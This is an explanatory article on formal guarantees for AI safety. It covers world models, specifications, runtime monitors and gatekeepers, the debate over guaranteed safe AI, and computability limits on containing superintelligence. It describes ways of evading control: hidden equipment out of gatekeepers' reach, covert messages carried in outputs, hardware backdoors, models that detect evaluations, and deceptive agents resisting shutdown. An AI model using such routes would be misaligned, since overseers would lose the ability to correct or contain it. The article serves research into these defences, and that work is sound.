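# Which AI threat models formal guarantees can reach and which fall outside them

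## What a formal guarantee is and which threats it is tested against

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, or a proved upper limit on the probability that the system lacks it. Computer scientists developed formal verification, the work of producing such proofs, for chips, programs and control systems. By 2014 they had used a single proof tool, KeYmaera, on designs for train control, air traffic management and robotic surgery, according to *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer, 2014). A decade later, seventeen researchers proposed a similar standard for advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They used the name guaranteed safe AI (GSAI) for a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that outsiders can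 audit. The proposal is ambitious because a proof needs an exact statement of what must not happen, and the harms people fear from AI range from a hacked power grid to a slow loss of human influence over society.

### Tests and proofs

Suppose a program squares whole numbers, and its users need the answer never to be negative. A tester might run it on every number from 1 to 40,000 and find nothing wrong. A mathematician could instead prove it for every input at once, because the square of any whole number is zero or more. But on a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits and wraps around when a result is too large, the square of 50,000 comes out as −1,794,967,296. The tester stopped too early to find this error. The mathematician's algebra was correct, but it applied to ideal whole numbers rather than the 32-bit numbers the computer uses.

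Both mistakes have counterparts in AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the tester's mistake with a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. That record supports an estimated failure rate of less than one per million miles, as long as driving conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold.

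The problem is worse for chatbots because some users look for failures on purpose. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of research priorities, cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. The review concludes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a system can do. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its own evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment, a problem that more tests of the same sort would not have solved.

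Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes the usual task in formal verification as showing that a model M of the system, in an environment E, satisfies a property P. For a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system; for a controller, it might be a model of the machine being steered. Writing E down helps by making the assumptions explicit, but people usually write it by hand and can get it wrong. Sanjit Seshia's *Sciduction* (2012) warns that verification can miss real bugs when E is wrong. It adds that P is rarely complete either, so deciding when to stop verifying often depends on whether the engineers have "written enough properties (and the right ones)".

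### A tank that must not overflow

Mitsch and colleagues use the classic example of a water tank. The water is at level x, and the tank's rim is at level M. At least once every T seconds, a controller picks a flow f, the rate at which the level will rise or fall. It may pick any f ≤ (M − x)/T. The level then changes at that rate until the controller picks again.

We can prove that the tank never overflows if the water starts at or below the rim. After t seconds, where t is at most T, the level is x + ft. If f is zero or negative, the water has not risen. If f is positive, then ft ≤ fT ≤ M − x, so the level is still at most M. The next turn therefore also starts with the water at or below the rim, so the same argument covers every later turn. For example, if the rim is at 100 centimetres, the water is at 90 and turns are ten seconds apart, the controller may raise the level by at most 1 centimetre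 per second.

The guarantee does not depend on how the controller chooses the flow. A neural network that nobody understands or a saboteur could choose it, and the tank would still be safe as long as something enforces the rule. This is a large part of why formal guarantees are appealing for AI.

The tank has all three components of GSAI. The world model is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs change its surroundings, in this case the equation for the water level together with the timing assumption. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, in this case x ≤ M. The verifier is the procedure that checks the system against the specification and returns a proof or a bound. Here it is a few lines of algebra, and in practice it is a program such as KeYmaera. Without a world model, one could still prove facts about the outputs, for instance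 that f never exceeds some number, but not that the floor stays dry.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a general definition. A policy π takes everything the AI system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range. They think society would ideally decide the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation.

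They then grade world models and specifications by how much safety each version would give if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges who go by intuition |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can check against models from the scientific literature | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets |
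| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks supplying the meaning of some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written specifications whose parts people have all audited |
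| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | A complete encoding of everything people might want |

The tank's specification is level 3. Designers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling the sensors very rigorously and the people nearby much more loosely. Verifiers have their own scale from 0 to 10, where ad hoc testing is level 1 and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. At level 8, the verifier can report after a finite time how much it has left uncovered. At level 9, it returns a sound bound on the probability of failure.

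### When the model is wrong

Real tanks do not follow the equation exactly. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) stress in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that any model of physics deviates from reality. Sensors and valves add further errors. Suppose the controller's clock runs slow, and it next acts after twelve seconds instead of ten. At a flow of 1 centimetre per second, the water then rises from 90 centimetres to 102, and the tank overflows even though the proof is correct.

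The standard remedy is a looser model. Suppose the engineers are confident that the delay never exceeds twelve seconds and that the valve never delivers more than 5 per cent above what the controller asks for. They can then write a model that allows every delay and flow within those limits. The rule becomes f ≤ (M − x)/(1.05 × 12), or about 0.79 centimetres per second with the water at 90, and the same proof still works. This model is a sound over-approximation, which means it allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, so what is safe in the model is safe in reality. It can predict the water level quite badly and still be sound, as long as it doesn't rule out anything that actually happens.

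The drawback is that the tank fills more slowly, and the looser the model, the slower it fills. If the model allows water to pour in at any rate, no rule will pass, and the engineers can prove nothing useful with the model, even though it is sound. Much of the dispute over GSAI is about whether a model of a person, a living cell or a society can be both sound and tight enough to be useful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that such models "remain challenging to construct" even for physics.

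The looser tank model uses nondeterminism, which is easy to confuse with probability. A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each outcome, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance that the valve sticks on a given turn. A nondeterministic model only lists the possible outcomes, so the verifier has to show that the tank is safe whether or not the valve sticks. The general definition above includes a set of distributions because a model can combine the two. If we know only that the valve sticks with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01, the guarantee has to hold for 0.01. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically, by specifying a class of possible behaviours for each person without predicting which one will occur. The verifier would then check the specification against every behaviour in the class.

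What if nobody is sure that the model is loose enough? Then the doubt can go into the guarantee itself, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for doing this. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, and suppose there is a proof that the system stays safe for n steps if the model is right. The model survives the first step with probability at least 1 − e. It survives the first two with probability at least (1 − e)(1 − e), and so on. So over n steps the system is safe with probability at least (1 − e)^n. (Strictly, e has to limit the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far.)

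Over 1,000 steps, the bound is only about 0.37 if e is 0.001, but about 0.999 if e is 0.000001. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps in a day, so even with the smaller e, the bound falls to about 0.92 after one day and to practically zero after a year.

A bound of 0.37 means the proof can show only that the chance of avoiding disaster is at least 37 per cent. The real chance may be higher, because a model can be wrong in ways that hurt nobody. The value of e is itself unproved. It is an estimate from data or somebody's judgement, and over a long run the guarantee can be no better than that estimate. Keeping the run short partly addresses this. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it must either pass verification again or go into a safe mode.

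A run-time monitor can also check the model while the system runs, by comparing measurements with what the model allows. If the water was at 90 centimetres and the controller chose a flow of 0.5, the loosened model allows a level of at most 96.3 centimetres by the next turn. A reading of 97 means something is wrong, perhaps a second inflow or a faulty sensor, and the monitor switches control to a simpler fallback that shuts the valve.

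Timing is the hard part of monitoring a physical system. In pure software it may be enough to halt the program when the forbidden event occurs, but in a physical system that is too late, because there is no way to go back and try something else. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a car that must keep at least one foot away from other cars. A monitor that checked for one foot of clearance could go off when a crash was already inevitable, so it has to check whether the car still has room to stop at its present speed. They prove that the system is safe while such a monitor's condition holds. They also prove that a fallback can recover from a physical departure from the model, but only if it acts from the moment the departure begins. The fallback must do more than switch the controller off, because that would be dangerous in a self-driving car on the motorway.

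Monitors can also help where nobody can write the model by hand. In *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) found a real treatment plant too complicated to model manually. They instead learned a set of Markov chains (models in which the next state depends only on the present one, with fixed probabilities) from one long log of the plant's operation and tested them on a second. Engineers can run these chains as monitors. The study aimed only to show that the plant is safe with high probability, or that it is not. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents, which would learn a model of their surroundings as they go and detect departures from their specification.

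All of this works only if measurements reveal a departure from the model early enough for a fallback to help. That is a reasonable hope for a water plant, but it is much less clear how to measure whether a chatbot has changed a voter's mind.

### Five threats

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what route and with what abilities. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies four risks from general-purpose AI (GPAI): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess these four. Deceptive agents, cyber offence, bioweapon uplift and persuasion all fall under these headings, but gradual disempowerment has no entry of its own.

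A deceptive agent is an AI system that misleads people about what it believes or how it will behave. The Singapore AI Safety Institute defines dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the system internally "believes", where researchers can find out what that is, and distinguishes it from incompetence, where the system's beliefs are inaccurate. People worry most about a system that recognises a test, behaves well during it, and later resists human attempts to direct it or shut it down.

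Cyberoffense is the use of AI to attack computer systems, for example by finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them and running many attacks at once. The attacker may be a person using an AI tool or an AI agent acting alone. The most serious cases involve critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies.

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using an AI system. In bioweapon uplift, the person becomes better able to make or release a dangerous pathogen. Researchers study uplift by comparing how well people do a task with and without the AI system.

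Persuasion becomes a threat when someone uses AI to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of a large population or of a few people who make high-stakes decisions. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives special weight to influence that builds up over many exchanges and that people do not know about or cannot reasonably detect.

Gradual disempowerment is a slow form of loss of control. AI systems gain more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence, until people no longer have meaningful control over their own institutions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, which takes the idea from Kulveit and colleagues, describes it as systemic change, so there may be no single misbehaving system to identify.

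### Four questions

How far a formal guarantee can reach into any of these depends on four questions.

1. Can anyone write the harm as a mathematical property?
2. Is there a sound model of the part of the world where the harm happens?
3. Does every route to the harm pass through an interface that the model includes?
4. Can anyone find the proof, and can a machine check it?

Verification researchers have known about similar difficulties for years. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed environment modelling, formal specification and computational engines among its five main challenges.

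The tank's property took three symbols to write down. It is harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting formula in which, roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. This is precise enough for a proof, but someone must still choose the default and assign every outcome a value between 0 and 1, which are the same things people disagree about. A stand-in for harm that is easier to specify may match it well in ordinary use but stop matching once a capable system starts to optimise for the stand-in.

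Even perfect physics would not be enough for soundness, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law alone. Those facts have to come from data, which introduces an error rate like the e above.

A guarantee about a system's interface doesn't cover effects that bypass the interface, and this gap is easy to overlook. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves limits on what software agents can do. Its proofs rely on effect exclusivity, the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside passes through the modelled interface. The method handles properties that a program can check from the agent's actions without interpreting what its words mean, so it leaves out truthfulness. Every proof also has a trusted base, which is everything it takes for granted, such as the specification, the proof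 checker and the hardware. An attacker who finds a flaw in the trusted base can get around the guarantee.

A few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, and people who trust that code don't need to understand the proof. Finding a proof is harder. The tank is a hybrid system, one that mixes separate decisions with continuous motion, and hybrid systems are undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. The arithmetic that remains is decidable, but Mitsch and colleagues point out that it can take time that grows doubly exponentially, so difficult proofs have needed a good deal of expert guidance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI-generated code could make verification practical at scale, but grants that verification cannot remove every risk. Making proofs easier to find would help a great deal where the other three answers are yes, but it would not fix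 the slow clock, which made the tank overflow even though the proof had already been found.

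## Published arguments over what formal guarantees can cover

The strongest claim for formal guarantees came eight months before the GSAI paper, when Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is the only path to advanced AI that people can be sure of controlling. Critics replied that proofs apply to symbols, while most of the dangers are in the real world. The two sides agree more about what formal guarantees can cover than the titles of their work suggest.

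### The claims of 2023 and 2024

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Graphics chips would enforce this by running only code that has such a proof. Neural networks would still discover useful algorithms, but other AI tools would turn them into ordinary code, since the networks themselves look too messy to verify. Secure chips in drones, laboratories and factories would check each sensitive action against a formal rule before the machine carried it out.

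Tegmark and Omohundro argue that anyone who wants an AI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should impose those requirements and never run a version that doesn't provably obey them. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, spread it by drone and publicise the attack with bots. Tegmark and Omohundro think provable infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage, including the last, where the bots would need a proof of humanness. They even suggest that networks of provable contracts could eliminate social dilemmas, in which everyone does worse because each person acts selfishly. In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

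"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases its claim that there is only one path on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so the argument is that if there is no proof that it is safe, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a capable adversary may find that sequence. This is right for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. But the theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, and nobody has a complete description of a power station or a person. In those cases, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms are too weak.

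Tegmark and Omohundro are more modest in the questions and answers at the end of the same paper. They don't claim to have a specification for "Don't harm humans", but they say the work is worth starting because success on easier targets such as cybersecurity would already be a huge win. For instance, it is easy to write a formal rule that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials.

Both men also co-wrote the GSAI paper, which makes weaker claims. Where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm, as long as the estimate converges as computing power grows. They want testing to continue alongside their approach, and they expect geofenced hardware and remote kill switches to be useful even if their more ambitious proposals fail.

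They also admit that there is no easy way to specify "harmful advice" for a chatbot. One could require only that it never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which is difficult with a black box. They say similar problems arise for a rule that an AI never lies, one of the requirements Tegmark and Omohundro had told people to impose.

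Despite the hedging, the GSAI paper's examples include household robots that ensure no harm comes to people and a "climate agent" whose geoengineering schemes verifiably stabilise the climate.

### What the critics say

Andrew Dickson criticised both papers in August 2024. He argued that, in the near term:

1. Nobody will get strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, only about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.
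2. Nobody will get them for threats that are hard to model, which include most or all of the threats of greatest concern.
3. The detailed measurements that such models have to start from will not be available.
4. AI will not give major help with the modelling until it is superintelligent, which is too late.
5. Any proof about a physical machine will have to come with intensive, continuous inspection of that machine.

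Dickson's main evidence is what engineers can do today. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool guaranteed that bugs inside the software would not make it fail, but the engineers had no guarantee about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor would not crash the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, removing every software failure would cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

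He makes the same point about self-driving cars. None comes with a proof that it won't crash, even though developers have spent heavily on them, lives are at stake, and engineers use formal methods on the cars' onboard models.

These comparisons are good evidence about current practice but weaker evidence about what is possible. PropCheck had no model of the Martian descent, so it shows the limits of proofs about code alone, and GSAI is a proposal to add the missing model. Omohundro also replied that the need for formal methods and the technology for them are both changing fast, so their rarity so far is weaker evidence than it seems.

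One commenter under Dickson's post found his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims somewhat reasonable, if uncharitable, but objected that he then treated the GSAI proposal as essentially the same and attacked a stronger version of it than the one proposed. (The dispute over DNA synthesisers is also partly about the strength of the claim, since "cannot make these listed pathogens" is much weaker than "cannot make anything harmful".) The complaint is fair about probabilities, since Dickson says that advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of zero, whereas the GSAI definition allows for a bound. It is less fair about ambition, given the climate agent.

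Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a short talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, though he is not hostile to the field. He has maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. He also attended the workshop where the GSAI paper took shape, but declined an offer of co-authorship because he didn't believe the paper's core claims.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that neural networks have far too many weights, the billions of numbers that determine their behaviour, for verification tools to handle usefully. He also objects that reality is partly unknown, so even with a proof relative to a world model, somebody must still show that the model matches the world. He doubts that people can avoid the danger by using AI only to build verified tools, because general AI will beat such tools at whatever machine learning does best, and anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly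 asking it what to do next.

The objection about weights doesn't apply to the main GSAI design. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the GSAI paper, largely agrees with the objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but says the approach doesn't depend on proofs about large networks. Omohundro describes a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world. The network can compute anything, but it has to submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof checks. The water tank's guarantee likewise didn't depend on who chose the flow. The objection is stronger against the 2023 hope of turning a network's knowledge into verified code.

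Omohundro's answer about tools and agents is less successful. He accepts that people can easily turn one into the other, and says this is why gatekeepers must guard the infrastructure. But a commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own equipment somewhere hidden, where no gatekeeper guards it, and effect exclusivity would then fail. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge, and said the period before all AI runs on provable infrastructure would be the most dangerous.

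### Sound models instead of exact ones

Dickson thinks a guarantee about how a new virus affects people would need a full physical simulation of the virus and the human body. Ammann replies that a sound over-approximation would be enough, as it was in the tank example.

Omohundro gives an example from school physics. A weight of mass m slides without friction on the end of a spring of stiffness k, so its distance x from the rest position obeys mx″ = −kx. Predicting exactly where the weight will be in an hour requires its exact starting position and velocity, but bounding its position requires only the stiffness and an upper limit on the energy. If v is the weight's velocity, the total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². The energy changes at the rate v(mx″ + kx), which is zero, so E stays constant. Since ½kx² can never exceed E, the weight never gets further than √(2E/k) from the rest position. If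 k is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 2 joules, the weight always stays within 20 centimetres of the rest position.

This answers much of Dickson's argument about data. He points out that Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain and ended up with 1.4 petabytes, which implies about 1.4 million petabytes for a whole brain. A proof wouldn't need all that data if brains obeyed some simple law like the conservation of energy, but one commenter thought it highly unlikely that such a law exists for complex neural networks. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but said that we can constrain them instead. Nobody in the exchange produced a sound model of human psychology, although one critic asked Ammann for a sketch of one.

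Ammann's own example, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, is less convincing. The robot trained entirely in simulation, where three extra springs modeled the soft rubber of the bat, and it learned to beat most people. As she says, this abstraction has no certified error bound. A simulation can be accurate enough to train a robot that wins most games and still be wrong in the rare case that matters for a guarantee.

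Dalrymple and colleagues answer the charge that the world is too complex to model by pointing to the most worrying scenarios, in which an AI carries out complicated plans with high reliability. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, it is predictable enough for accurate world models. But a guarantee has to rule out every plan that would work, which takes more knowledge of the world than an attacker needs to foresee the results of one. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI, where nobody could audit it.

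They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. That is true, and stating those assumptions openly is an advantage over testing, but it doesn't make any particular model sound. The reply about soundness therefore works for systems with known laws, such as springs and tanks, but for people and societies it only describes what a solution would look like.

### Short horizons with a backup plan

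Dickson accepts that guarantees might hold over short periods. Ammann thinks such guarantees could be very useful, and points to the black-box simplex architecture. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues developed it in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are software-controlled machines such as robots and aircraft.

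The design has three parts. An advanced controller tries to get the job done, a baseline controller makes backup plans, and a decision module checks those plans and keeps one in store. In a self-driving car, each step would go like this:

1. The advanced controller proposes a single command, such as "keep driving".
2. The baseline controller builds a plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe: keep driving for one step, then pull over and stop.
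3. The decision module checks the whole plan against a model of the car and the road, allowing for every disturbance in the model.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
5. The car carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it. When only one command remains, the car keeps repeating it, so a parked car stays parked.

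Suppose a lorry is blocking the next stretch of roadside, so the latest plan fails its check. The car then follows the rest of the previous plan and pulls over before it reaches the lorry.

The safety proof is an induction, as it was for the water tank. The car starts with a plan that is safe forever. After the car carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still safe forever, and the decision module replaces it only with another such plan. The car therefore always has a plan that is safe forever, however badly the two controllers behave. Only the decision module and its model have to be right, whereas older simplex designs needed a backup controller that engineers had proved safe in advance.

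Mehmood and colleagues tried this in simulation with F-16 fighters that all flew towards the centre of a circle. With three aircraft, a collision-avoidance system built from neural networks let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near miss. When the same networks served as the baseline controller, under a decision module that enforced a 1,500-foot minimum separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, so a one-foot model error could have broken the 1,500-foot rule, although the planes would still have been far from a near miss.

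Ammann says the advanced controller needs checking only about two steps ahead. That is true, but the backup plan behind it has to be safe forever. The design works where there is a safe state to retreat to, such as a car stopped at the roadside or aircraft flying in circles that don't cross. No such state exists once a file has been stolen or a message has been read. The reply therefore meets Dickson's objection for many machines, provided that the model is accurate, but does little for harms that nobody can undo.

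*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that run-time monitoring was the most mature way to check the planned actions of AI agents that use software tools, and the only one in demonstrated production use. However, its guarantees covered only one or a few steps ahead. Monitoring also has a drawback, which the survey calls the verifier tax. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to finish the task safely. Similarly, a self-driving car whose decision module rejects every new plan would be safe but could not complete a trip.

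In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called run-time monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That criticism doesn't hold for guarantees that depend on a model, because the monitor is there in case the model is wrong.

GSAI verifies a fixed policy against a fixed model, but *Epistemic Traps* (2026) warns that a system that keeps learning could later settle into harmful behaviour, or never settle and keep switching between behaviours. Verifying the system again at regular intervals would help only if it changed little between checks. A gatekeeper that checks every action is less exposed to this problem, because its checks don't depend on how the system came to propose the action. The paper also warns that a policy could pass checks made against the agent's own mistaken model of the world. That is less of a problem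 for GSAI, whose world model is separate from the policy and can be audited.

### Specifications for one job at a time

Because safety is hard to specify, Ammann proposes that engineers list only the states a particular system must avoid and the goal it should reach, without trying to write down everything people value. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can write a rule about how a car should move around people even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

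This works when the specification concerns the system that someone wants to protect, but much less well when it concerns harm to everything else, as another commenter under Dickson's post explained. Suppose an agent may use the internet, and an old database server somewhere has an unknown bug that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. A programmer could hope to prove that the agent's own software resists attack, but proving that the agent never triggers the bug would first require writing down all the ways innocent-looking requests can damage systems that nobody has listed. Software is also the easy case, because it at least behaves in ways that people can reproduce exactly.

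An output that meets its specification might carry a hidden message. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. If 1,000 answers would pass, it could convey about ten bits by choosing among them. Few useful tasks have a unique answer (many programs sort a list correctly), so in practice engineers would have to accept a limit on the number of bits instead.

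Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs, but he saw little evidence that it would help much with writing models and specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro had good reasons to be optimistic about proofs. They treat finding a proof as a search, and splitting the proof into parts makes the search far smaller. If every extra symbol doubles the number of candidates, a 40-symbol proof has about a trillion candidates, while two separate 20-symbol proofs have about two million in total.

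AI has since made proofs much easier to find, but specifications are still the bottleneck. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that translations of ordinary language into formal rules are usually well formed but often change the meaning. A system could then be proven to follow the wrong rule. Dickson was right to separate the two problems. His argument that human-level AI would add little because experts have already spent millions of hours on modelling is less convincing. If AI did the work of thousands of times as many experts, that would be a very large change. Ammann wants AI to draft the models and human experts to audit them, so auditing time may become the limit.

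### Tying a proof to a machine

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will help rivals cooperate. A company or government could show others that its system meets an agreed specification, and they could check the proof without having to trust whoever supplied it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, which states ratified partly because each could verify what the others were doing.

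Dickson asks how anyone would know that a real machine matches the one described in the proof. The real one might have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Someone using a chatbot on a remote server can't inspect the machine at all.

Cryptography can solve part of this problem. The developer publishes the proof with a digital fingerprint of the exact program it covers. A secure chip in the server computes the fingerprint of the program it is running and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. The user checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. Ammann adds that such a system could prove some facts, such as that a group of computers stayed under an agreed limit on the computing power used for training, without revealing anything else. This largely solves the problem of checking what a distant server is running, as long as the chip can be trusted.

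Tegmark and Omohundro propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's keys, though they note that an attacker might set them off on purpose to shut a system down. Their own example of a hardware attack is a tiny capacitor hidden in a chip, which a rare instruction gradually charges until it opens a backdoor. The sensors won't help if the flaw was there when the chip left the factory, so they also call for protected manufacturing and for chips that people can inspect. This is close to what Dickson said any such proof would need.

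Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Moon and Varshney's 2026 proofs about software agents leave out hardware and timing. Anyone can check a proof's logic anywhere, but to confirm that the proof applies to a particular machine, the parties need inspectors or a chip that they all trust. The comparison with nuclear treaties favours Dickson, because those treaties also rely on on-site inspections.

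### What GSAI is for

Ammann thinks GSAI suits domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as power grids, supply chains and research and development processes. She doesn't claim that it can address every AI risk. She thinks it is a poor fit for chatbots, because language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She also thinks it is a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out. For example, a grid operator can't know when one household will boil a kettle, but can put a useful upper bound on the demand from a million households if they don't all boil one at the same time.

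She also limits the kind of AI that GSAI is meant to handle. It is already more capable than systems that could significantly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm, but it cannot yet discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. The upper limit makes sense because world models rest on known physics, and an AI that could use unknown effects might escape any of them. Within this range, the aim is containment. People would get useful work out of a powerful AI without giving it any other way to affect the world, and without needing to change its goals.

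Ammann argues for containing AI in this range partly because it may be able to exploit human psychology. Containment would mostly avoid the need to model psychology, because people wouldn't deal with the AI directly. This protects the users of the contained system, but not people who talk to somebody else's chatbot.

Hatfield-Dodds finds this kind of argument frustrating. When advocates defend GSAI as feasible, he says, they talk about closed domains that science understands well. When they argue that it is important, they talk about the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI in general. He grants that these are often different people. But once the claims are narrow enough to be feasible, the critics dispute much less of them:

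| Area | Tegmark and Omohundro | Ammann | Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure software | Easy to specify and a good place to start | Could end the contest between attackers and defenders | Both support it; Hatfield-Dodds says it can't replace other safety work |
| Power plants and grids | Verified code on tamper-resistant hardware | A good fit | Dickson expects proofs about the control software only |
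| Cars and drones | Drones that won't fly without a safety proof | Self-driving cars are a current or near-term use | Dickson expects fewer deaths, but no proof against crashes |
| Chatbots | AI that provably never lies | A poor fit | Dickson expects no proof that they will never misinform; Hatfield-Dodds excludes natural language |

Even a commenter under Ammann's post who dismissed most of the plan as embryonic or vaporware thought the part about software security was worth saving. Only the 2023 paper claims that formal guarantees can cover chatbots, and Ammann and the critics agree that the guarantees can't reach them.

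The main disagreement is over whether engineers can build sound and useful models of physical systems. Ammann thinks they can for many systems. Hatfield-Dodds calls that idea "risible", but says he would love to see a demonstration, even if it meant losing a bet he has made on the subject. One defender replied that the GSAI paper was less than a year old and that, as far as the defender knew, no GSAI researcher had promised significant projects for 2024. That was a reasonable excuse for having no demonstration then, but it becomes weaker each year without one.

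## Theorems on what no general verifier can decide

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Other critics argue that verification would fail even with a perfect model. They rely on computability theory, the study of which problems an algorithm can solve. Its classic theorems concern procedures that must handle every possible program, but a developer may need a proof about only one.

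### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice's theorem, from his 1951 dissertation, concerns what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints a zero. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property, meaning return the right yes-or-no answer in finite time. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which a computer can check by counting.

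Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, gave a short proof of the safety version. Suppose someone had a perfect safety checker, which could tell whether any given program would ever perform some forbidden action. Take any program T that can't perform the action itself, and build a new program with two steps:

1. Run T.
2. If T finishes, perform the forbidden action.

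The new program performs the action if and only if T finishes. The checker's verdict on it would therefore reveal whether T ever finishes.

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes or runs forever, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose an algorithm H could do this. We could then write a program that applies H to its own code, loops forever if H returns "finishes", and finishes if H returns "runs forever". H would be wrong about this program either way, so H can't exist. A perfect safety checker can't exist either, because it could be used to build H.

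Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, but they define containment strictly. The control strategy must block the system whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise, so a strategy that blocked everything would be safe but fail the definition. They also assume that the system can simulate any program and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, agrees that powerful AI is uncontainable, but notes that this proof works only for arbitrary programs.

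### Rulebooks for programs that an AI writes

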